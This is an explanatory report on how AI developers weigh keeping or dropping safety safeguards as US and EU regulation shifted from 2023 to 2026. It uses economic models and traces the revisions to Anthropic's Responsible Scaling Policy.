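# How AI developers adjust safety practices when regulation might be relaxed

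## AI safeguards, the rules behind them, and the political swings of 2023 to 2026

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, block dangerous requests and guard the trained model files against theft. Some of these protections exist because customers and staff want them, and others because a law requires them or may soon. From 2023 to 2026, legal pressure changed direction several times in the United States and weakened in Europe, and each change gave developers a reason to reconsider which protections they still needed.

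Suppose a developer holds back each new model for six weeks while outside biologists check whether it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In mid-September 2026, the company's managers could have expected Congress to require some such test soon anyway. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that three senators were negotiating a bill with a "duty of care" for AI developers. The bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the bill to face difficulties but still considered it the most likely route to action that year. By September 29 the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall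 out in Senate*, reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told them any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the November election.

The managers have to decide what to do with the six weeks. The money the company spent designing the test is a *sunk cost*, which dropping the test will not recover. The company can save only the *running cost*, which includes the biologists' fees for every future model and the sales lost to rivals during each wait. The managers have to weigh that saving against *reversal risk*, the chance that a withdrawn rule returns or is replaced by a stricter one. This risk became clear five weeks after the talks stalled, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, described plans for bills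 that would require independent testing of advanced AI. A company that had cut its test in October would have made an *early response*, meaning a change in conduct made before a rule changes because the company expects it to change. The company in this example is invented, but the dates are real.

### Safeguards, commitments and safety frameworks

A *safeguard* is a working measure that lowers risk, such as a misuse filter, a pre-release test, security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a safety team. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how, in spring 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software. The limit may have had other purposes, but it worked as a safeguard because an attacker without an account could not use the model.

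A *commitment* is a company's public statement that it will or will not do something, whether or not a working safeguard backs it. Google, Microsoft and xAI made one that same spring, when they said they would give the US government early access to their models. This commitment can protect people only after a company hands over a model and someone tests it.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A House draft bill from June 2026, summarized in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), shows what lawmakers want in such a document. Large developers would have to publish whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than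 $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to publish the thresholds behind that judgment and their plans for securing unreleased weights, responding to safety incidents and managing risks from models used inside the company. A framework therefore includes both descriptions of safeguards already in use and commitments about what the company will do if a future test goes badly.

A company can drop a safety commitment without removing the safeguard behind it, or weaken the safeguard while keeping the commitment. In 2024 leading AI companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge to develop detection tools for AI-generated content and to assess their models for risks to elections. It expired at the end of that year. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the successor to the meeting that produced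 the pledge, featured no effort to replace it. The expiry does not show whether any signatory also dismantled its detection tools. A company could also keep the sentence "we test every model before release" on its website while cutting the test from six weeks to four days. That would remove most of the protection, and it would be harder to spot than a lapsed pledge and probably worse for the public.

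Deleting a safety commitment from a public document saves a developer no money by itself, but it leaves the developer free to cut spending later. Outsiders can notice the deletion the same day by comparing two versions of the document. Cutting a safety test saves money immediately, and outsiders may learn of it only through a leak, an audit or an accident. The public record therefore covers AI developers' commitments much better than their safeguards, and counting deleted promises could overstate or understate the change in actual protection.

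### Four kinds of rollback

*Rollback* here means loosening, delaying or ending a rule or its enforcement. There are four kinds, which affect developers differently.

Repeal is the most straightforward way to relax regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instructed AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, and three days later he signed a replacement that, according to Platformer, "effectively ended safety testing requirements". A firm that had already built its testing operation could save only the cost of running it.

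A delay postpones a rule without removing it. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses such as law enforcement, employment and critical infrastructure. According to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the European Parliament and member states agreed in 2026 to move the deadline for those requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. A developer halfway through its compliance work can slow down, but it knows when the requirements will apply, unless legislators postpone them again.

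When enforcement weakens, the law's text stays the same, but the government inspects less, sues less or settles for smaller fines. AI offers few clear examples because its main safety laws are so new. The closest is probably Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which changed no state's statute but gave states reasons to hesitate before enforcing one. Firms still have a legal duty to comply, and a later government may pursue violations from the period of weak enforcement if the time limit for bringing a case has not run out.

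Finally, some expected rules are never adopted. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set common standards for lawsuits over harm from AI. (*Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* dates the withdrawal to February 2026, but Kraus had already dated it to the first half of 2025.) Britain kept postponing its own AI legislation. The invented developer with the six-week test is also in this position. This kind of rollback is hard to study because there is no date on which the law changed, and a firm that prepared for the rule and then gave up has not broken any law.

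### The swings, and where each stands

Many of the American entries below turn on *preemption*, which means federal law overriding state law.

| Date | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to January 2025 | Biden orders safety tests and the sharing of results; Trump revokes the order on January 20, 2025 | No longer in force; a voluntary review scheme began in 2026 |
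| July 2025 | Senate strips a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, 99 to 1 | Never became law |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | The state laws in the next row remain on the books |
| 2025 and 2026 | California and New York, then Illinois, enact safety laws for the most advanced models | All three are law; California's took effect in January 2026 |
| 2026 | EU legislators agree to delay parts of the AI Act | New high-risk deadline under the deal: December 2027 |
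| June to September 2026 | House and Senate drafts combine preemption with new federal duties | None has passed |
| September to November 2026 | Trump calls AI fears a "hoax", then accepts "guardrails", then opposes "robust regulation" | No presidential support for strong mandatory rules |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win the House and Senate | They take control in January 2027; Trump keeps the veto |

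The campaign against state laws came closest to success in the spring of 2025, when the House passed the 10-year ban. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), who co-wrote a rival bill, recalls the Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban as a narrow escape. That description doesn't fit the margin, but it fairly reflects how far the ban had advanced. Supporters tried again through the annual defense bill. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that it "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

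Nine days later Trump acted alone, signing an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The task force started on January 10, 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened states that had AI laws with the loss of broadband and other grants, though the White House said it would spare laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, as Fortune (2026) reported. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. The administration needs a court or Congress to do that, and in March 2026 it asked Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) describes objections from lawmakers in the states with the strictest laws. A year after the order, all three frontier safety laws were still on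 the books, and according to Trahan, New York's governor wanted to build on that state's version.

The federal drafts of 2026 are harder to classify because they were only partly a rollback. The June draft in the House, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would also have created the framework duties described above, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office replied in effect that state attorneys general would still enforce the standards, which would now be federal. For a developer, the net result depends on which set of duties is stricter and who actually enforces them.

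The sponsors then spent seven weeks reworking the draft into the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and sharper provisions on audits and incident reports, according to Capitol Releases. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). It went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January, when the new members take their seats. Trahan is already writing a tougher version that would let the government pause a model if its developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk. The stalled Senate draft would also override state laws, and the dispute there was over who runs the safety tests.

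Meanwhile, the administration had partly reversed itself. In early 2025, its officials mocked the idea of AI safety. After Mythos arrived, the government concluded that the model's hacking ability posed a national security risk, and by spring 2026 officials were discussing formal review of new models before release. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies. This was less than a year and a half after he revoked Biden's order, with no election in between. Policy can therefore reverse without the other party winning. A sufficiently alarming model can lead a president to bring back a version of a rule he scrapped, though in this case he made it voluntary instead of mandatory.

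Trump's remarks varied even more in the autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). A compliance officer who based policy on these statements would have had to revise it every few weeks. Trump has been more consistent on mandatory rules, and Claims Journal notes that he has repeatedly dismissed calls for them.

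The presidential veto limits what the midterms can change by themselves. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, puts the party at a minimum of 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so Democrats would need about a dozen Republican senators and 35 House Republicans. They do gain control of committees, and can summon executives and attach AI rules to bills that must pass every year. Some Democrats want to move at once. Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a November 19 letter demanding that the next Senate majority leader have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think the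 election could lead to a federal standard.

### Why the evidence has to come partly from other industries

The AI industry alone provides too little evidence to show how firms respond to political swings like these. It has too few firms to compare. The Reuters report that Stan relayed named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. The evidence also covers too few years, during which models, revenues and politics all changed together. A company that shortened a test in 2025 may have been reacting to politics in Washington or a rival's launch, or it may have found a quicker test. Environmental, financial and labor regulation has affected many more firms over several decades, as governments tightened and loosened the rules. Researchers who use that record rely heavily on two study designs.

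A *close-election study* compares places where a party barely won with places where it barely lost. When a few hundred votes decide a race, rain on election day could have changed the result, so the winner is close to random. The two groups of places should therefore be alike, on average, in everything except who governs. Comparing all the places each party governs would be misleading, because those places also differ in income, industry and much else. If factories pollute more where one party barely won, that party's victory is the likely cause. The study cannot show which of the winner's many policies was responsible, and the result may not apply where elections are never close.

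A *before-and-after comparison with a control group* takes firms that a rule change affected and firms that it did not, and subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other:

effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (control firms after − control firms before)

Suppose one state stops inspecting workplaces and its injuries rise from 10 to 16 per thousand workers, while injuries in a neighboring state that kept its inspectors rise from 9 to 11. The estimated effect is (16 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 4 injuries per thousand. This estimate is accurate only if both states would have followed the same trend without the change and firms did not respond early. If firms in the first state had begun relaxing their safety practices a year ahead, when the end of inspections merely looked likely, the starting injury rate might have been 8 without that early response instead of 10.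 The true effect would then be 6, and the method would miss a third of it. The method is also harder to apply to AI because a change in federal policy reaches every American developer on the same day, leaving no unaffected domestic group for comparison.

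## Four views of what firms do when regulation recedes

Economists, AI executives and their critics disagree about what would happen to the six-week pathogen test if Congress stopped threatening to require it. Their answers fall into four views, and few people hold only one. On the *deterrence view*, the managers cut the test because nobody will punish them. On the *persistence view*, they keep it because they have already built it, customers want it and Congress may yet require it. On the *rivalry view*, they watch other developers more closely than they watch Congress, and drop the test when a competitor gains by skipping its own. On the *paperwork view*, the public loses little either way, because the test mostly produced documents or kept small competitors out.

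### Conduct follows the threat of enforcement

The deterrence view comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from spending the same time and money on something else. Offenders need no special character, only different costs and benefits. He wrote the value of an offense to the offender as

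value = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offense, F is the punishment expressed in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction. Raising p or F lowers the value, so fewer people offend. Becker also cited research on seven kinds of American felony in which offenses usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Burglars are a poor stand-in for compliance departments. But if companies respond in the same way, a government that leaves large fines in the statute and stops inspecting has given up the more effective of its two tools.

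Becker's account applies only when there is a law to break, and American AI developers have had few. In July 2026, a Democracy Now! interviewer noted that Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long warned about unregulated AI, calls AI the only US industry "less regulated than sandwiches". At the federal level, developers have mostly faced the threat of a law.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained how the threat of regulation alone can change what companies do. People who want a law have to bear the cost of organizing and campaigning for it. Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 100 to voters and winning it would cost them 60. If companies do nothing, voters campaign. If companies volunteer safeguards that already give voters 45 of the 100, the law would add only 55, so voters don't campaign and the companies avoid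 the stricter rule. If a new president then vetoes such bills and the cost of winning rises to 90, safeguards worth a little over 10 are enough to prevent a campaign. The companies can withdraw most of what they volunteered, even though no law has changed.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their toxic releases as membership grew. The measure is imperfect, since people who join such groups may also complain to the factory directly or buy from someone else.

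*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. An industry-wide safety pledge could therefore be very useful to AI developers for placating these groups while Congress is considering a law, and much less useful afterwards.

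There is some evidence of the same mechanism inside technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work, a broad category that includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. It recommends that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get companies to build capacity for this work. If expecting a rule leads companies to build capacity, they may let that capacity shrink when they stop expecting the rule. However, 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners think influences their employers than of how strong those influences are.

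Tegmark puts the view more harshly. After Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

### Safeguards outlast the rule

Defenders of the persistence view often start with the money a company has already spent. That money is a sunk cost, so the argument is weak by itself, but past spending also changes future costs. The developer has already trained its reviewers and written its test questions, so the next test is cheaper than the first. If it dismisses its biologists and a rule then takes effect, it has to recruit and train a new team.

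The stronger argument is that people outside the government want the safeguard too. *Other enforcers* are those who can still penalize a firm when a government loosens its rules, such as a state, a court, an insurer or a customer. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes customers in this role. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Anthropic's model more secure. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen prompts for attempts to get around its restrictions, and it has a team that investigates suspicious users. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "businesses value trust and reliability".

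But these customers pay for only some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that won't leak its secrets or invent figures, but it has much less reason to pay for testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because that testing protects strangers. Kahn also reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, was winning business customers largely because it was better at their tasks, especially coding. So the persistence view looks more plausible for misuse filters and data security than for tests that look for risks of rare disasters.

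Some safeguards may pay for themselves by making a company more efficient. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies find well-designed governance frameworks streamline their development, and that clear rules reduce uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Lyon, who also worked on the toxic-chemicals study, discusses the equivalent "win/win" theory of pollution in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. The theory holds that waste is a symptom of inefficient production, so cleaning up saves money. Lyon called the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious".

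Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled how much safety the market would produce without a rule. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency bears the damage. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add training of its own before it competes for customers. More training data lowers an agency's costs, with diminishing returns:

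cost per sale = cost with a perfectly trained model + error penalty ÷ (safety data)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly the cost of errors falls as training data increases. If β were 0.5, an agency would need four times the data to halve that cost.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profit, because an agency with lower costs takes sales from the others. The developer may spend too little, because the fees give it only part of the gain from its safety work. A mandatory minimum raises safety in the model, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier, simpler model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules could backfire by lowering investment.

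The model partly supports the persistence view. It covers everyday errors such as toxic text and bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model's main version also has a single developer, so it leaves out the pressure to release before a competitor does.

### Rivals matter more than regulators

Real developers do have that worry. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with its safety work. Suppose two developers each run a costly test, and one of them earns the following yearly profits, in millions of dollars:

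| | Rival keeps its test | Rival drops its test |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Developer keeps its test** | 90 | 60 |
| **Developer drops its test** | 100 | 80 |

The developer earns more by dropping the test whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop their tests and earn $80 million each. Both would have preferred to keep them and earn $90 million each, because an accident at either company would hurt the whole industry. A law that reliably fines any developer $25 million for skipping the test changes the choice. Dropping the test now earns $75 million instead of $90 million if the rival keeps its test, and $55 million instead of $60 million if the rival drops it too. Both therefore keep the test, and each is $10 million better off than without the law.

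A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, and in 2026 AI companies and their staff repeatedly asked for one. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta wrote a letter asking for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In an essay that weekend, Amodei warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that on a single day in early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits, and concluded that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other". These appeals are commitments at most,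 and the companies give up little by making them unless a law passes or the companies slow down.

Critics reply that the companies helped create the race they now complain about. Tegmark told Axios that the race is the companies' own fault because they stalled meaningful regulation for years. He said it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Abiri thinks companies and politicians use talk of a race to justify removing safety oversight, and cites submissions that OpenAI and Google made to the US government in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle.

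In economic theory, even a company that behaves well can have a reason to prefer bad rules. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, some firms lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from being "good citizens" under them. They profit because socially responsible employees create value by correcting the resulting harm, and the firm captures part of that value. An AI developer might similarly attract committed researchers or cautious customers partly because the law requires so little of other developers.

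The companies' records differ, however. Fortune reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and has opposed groups funded by OpenAI's investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race but doubts that the industry should police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and was winning the race, a position in which a slowdown would benefit it.

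The critics' reply weakens the companies' credibility more than it weakens the rivalry view. A developer that lobbied against a law in 2025 may still be unable to keep running an expensive test in 2026 if its rivals don't run it. But the reply is a reason to have less sympathy for a developer that drops a safeguard "because of competitors" after fighting a law that would have bound those competitors.

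### Looser rules cost little safety

David Sacks, the investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, thinks the proposed rules would do harm. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports his argument that a federal AI agency would make models wait in "long queues" for approval, like drivers at a department of motor vehicles, and would handicap the United States against China, which he says would not adopt the same constraints. Sacks accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily afford to follow. He also considers advanced AI "too powerful to centralize", so a rule that left it in a few hands would create another risk.

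Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) makes the same charge, and the December appeals revived it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies might just want to block new competitors. Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

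Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a threshold for revenue or training costs. Kahn compares the rules to food safety law, which is probably easier for large chains to follow than for small restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the law. Arguments about regulatory capture tend to overlook that a rule can favor big companies and still prevent harm. Evidence that a rule protects incumbents therefore doesn't show that repealing it would be safe.

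The other part of the paperwork view concerns *symbolic compliance*, which means adopting the documents and procedures a rule requires without changing the underlying risk. If a company's risk assessment never delays or alters a model, the public loses nothing when the company stops writing it. Deng and colleagues address this problem by recommending rules that put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance", but their review doesn't estimate how much existing compliance is symbolic.

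Some firms follow a rule as narrowly as they can. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned which strategies paid best. When the rule was clear enough for a computer to check, 41 percent of firms ended up just inside the legal limit, compared with 37 percent under a vaguer rule, and harm to consumers rose. The simulation used invented costs and harms, so the figures don't describe a real industry. But this kind of gaming fits the deterrence view better than the paperwork view, because a firm that stays just inside the limit has some reason to change its behavior when the government moves the limit.

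The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws an optimistic lesson from air pollution. After the 2024 election, it compared three-year periods under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, and found that nearly all major pollutants fell under each president. Reductions were mostly larger under Trump than under Biden, despite Trump's deregulation. R Street argues that Obama's officials had overstated the benefits of the rules Trump removed, in part by counting the same benefits under several rules. It also credits market forces, noting that cheap natural gas helped the country meet the targets of the Clean Power Plan a decade early, even though Trump rolled back that Obama climate rule.

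R Street's remaining explanation is that the first Trump administration left the national air quality standards largely untouched, and R Street considers these among the most important rules for public health. This weakens the case for wider deregulation, because the record shows only what happened when a government removed some rules and kept the central ones. AI developers have no federal equivalent of those standards. National totals also can't show whether particular plants polluted more after a rollback while others closed or switched to gas.

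### A rule for keeping or dropping a safeguard

A simple calculation shows where the four views differ. Let *c* be the yearly running cost of a safeguard and *b* its yearly private benefit, such as extra sales to cautious customers. Let *p* be the yearly chance that the company pays a penalty *F* for lacking the safeguard. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the withdrawn rule returns, and *R* the cost of rebuilding the safeguard if it does.

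A company that drops the safeguard saves *c* but loses *b* and faces an average penalty of *pF*, so it saves c − b − pF a year. If the rule has the same chance of returning every year, the average wait is 1/q years, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. Then the company has to pay *R*. Dropping the safeguard is worthwhile if the savings during the wait exceed the cost of rebuilding:

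(c − b − pF) ÷ q > R

Multiplying by *q* and rearranging gives the opposite condition, under which the company keeps the safeguard:

**c < b + pF + qR**

Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million a year and brings in $4 million, the penalty is $50 million, and the rule has a 25% chance of returning each year.

| Situation | b | pF | qR | Total | Choice when c = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Active enforcement (p = 0.2, R = 12) | 4 | 10 | 3 | 17 | Keep |
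| Weak enforcement (p = 0.02, R = 12) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Drop |
| Weak enforcement, costly rebuilding (p = 0.02, R = 24) | 4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | Keep |

Under weak enforcement, dropping the safeguard saves 5 a year for an average of four years, or 20 in total. This is worthwhile if rebuilding the safeguard costs 12, but not if it costs 24. At a rebuilding cost of 12, the company drops the safeguard once the yearly chance of a penalty falls below 6 percent. A government could therefore cut that chance from 20 percent to 10 percent without changing the company's decision, but a smaller further cut, to below 6 percent, would lead the company to drop the safeguard.

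The same calculation works for a rule that doesn't exist yet. No penalty applies, so *p* is zero, and *q* becomes the chance that the rule arrives. Suppose the developer with the six-week test has the costs in the table's first row and, in mid-September 2026, puts the yearly chance of a federal rule at 60 percent. The right side of the condition is 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, so the developer keeps the test. If it lowers its estimate to 20 percent because of the stalled Senate talks, the total falls to 6.4 and it drops the test. This is an early response because the law hasn't changed.

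On the deterrence view, companies keep safeguards mainly because of *pF* and the fear of a new rule, so they drop them when both shrink. On the persistence view, *b* and *R* are large, and *c* is small once a company has built the safeguard. On the rivalry view, competitors partly determine *c*. Someone who holds the paperwork view can accept this arithmetic and still think the public loses little when a company drops the safeguard.

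The condition leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Discounting.** Companies value money now more than money later. At a constant rate this matters little, because it shrinks both the later savings and the rebuilding cost. With a 10 percent discount rate, the company in the table's last row would weigh its yearly saving of 5 against about 5.5 instead of 6, and would still keep the safeguard.
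- **Attitudes to risk.** The term *pF* treats a 20 percent chance of losing $50 million and a 2 percent chance of losing $500 million as equal. A company that the larger loss would bankrupt may disagree.
- **Rivals' reactions.** If a competitor's decision to skip its test doubled *c* to 20 through lost sales, the company would drop its own test even under active enforcement, since 20 is more than 17.
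- **Managers' convictions.** Some executives will pay for a safeguard that loses money because they think it is right, and some will drop a profitable one because they think it is pointless.
- **Harm to outsiders.** If dropping a test added a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, ten times the cost of the test. It would affect the company's decision only as far as courts, customers or regulators made the company pay.

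### The quantities in dispute

The four views disagree mostly about the size of these quantities, which researchers can partly measure. They can check whether AI developers since 2023 have dropped safeguards when federal policy changed or when a rival launched a model. Other industries offer evidence on how long before a legal change firms start to respond. Power plants help researchers separate running costs from sunk costs, because an operator can switch off pollution equipment that it has already bought. Researchers can learn about *q*, the chance that the old rules return, from how investors react to rollbacks. The values of *b* and *p* depend heavily on customers, insurers, states and courts, which may keep pressing firms after a federal agency stops. Harm to outsiders is the hardest quantity to measure, since a company can drop a safeguard against a rare disaster and go years without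 an accident.

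## What AI developers dropped, kept and added

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with dated notes on each revision. Readers can use the notes to track one developer's promises through Biden's testing order, Trump's repeal of it and the partial return to Biden's approach in 2026.

### The pledge to pause

The 2023 version consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to guard it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company called each package of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank until it understood the risks better. Anthropic also committed to pause development and release if it couldn't get the safeguards ready before a model reached the next level,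 Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI.

Anthropic began loosening the policy in October 2024 with version 2.0, which doubled the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six and replaced several fixed testing rules with more general ones. The new version also made it easier for Anthropic to relax its own restrictions. The 2023 text had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The new text allowed it if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. People still disagree about how binding the pledge was.

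In the same month, Anthropic listed requirements it had not fully met, and the list is still in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

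Two smaller retreats followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's filters, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the month it first applied it.

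That May, it switched on ASL-3 safeguards, which matter more than either retreat. They rely mainly on *classifiers*, separate AI models that read users' messages and the main model's replies and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. No federal law required the safeguards, and the US government was moving away from AI rules that spring.

### The February 2026 rewrite

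On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It removed the language that had implied a pause and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It had committed to protect its future models against theft by state-backed hackers, a standard that the research organization RAND calls Security Level 4, but now only recommended this to the industry as a whole. It also dropped its promise to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, explaining how it had reduced the model's risks to an acceptable level.

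Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also changed its starting position. It used to start with strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't do the same. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to go further if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests no longer produced clear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing these tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had come out before the trial ended. Evidence like this was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

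The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that governments had moved toward prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and that discussions about safety had made little progress at the federal level. The third was that a single company might be unable to put the higher safeguards in place. RAND describes its top standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible", and thinks a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

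Anthropic discusses rivals more in the policy itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. So the company gave up the pledge before any rival had forced it to choose. This resembles an early response to a rollback, except that Anthropic expected a change in competitors' behavior, not in the law.

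Williams and Freund relay another argument from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a real problem, though any company could use it as an excuse to drop a burdensome commitment.

### What Anthropic kept and added

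Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which include the weapons filters, the vetting of users who get exemptions, the rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and the security controls. Version 3.4 commits the company to "maintain or improve" them whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

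This pattern fits the condition for keeping a safeguard, c < b + pF + qR, reasonably well. Anthropic wrote that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs", so *c* was tolerable and much of the expense had already been incurred. It had not yet built the safeguards it stopped promising, and some might have been impossible to build.
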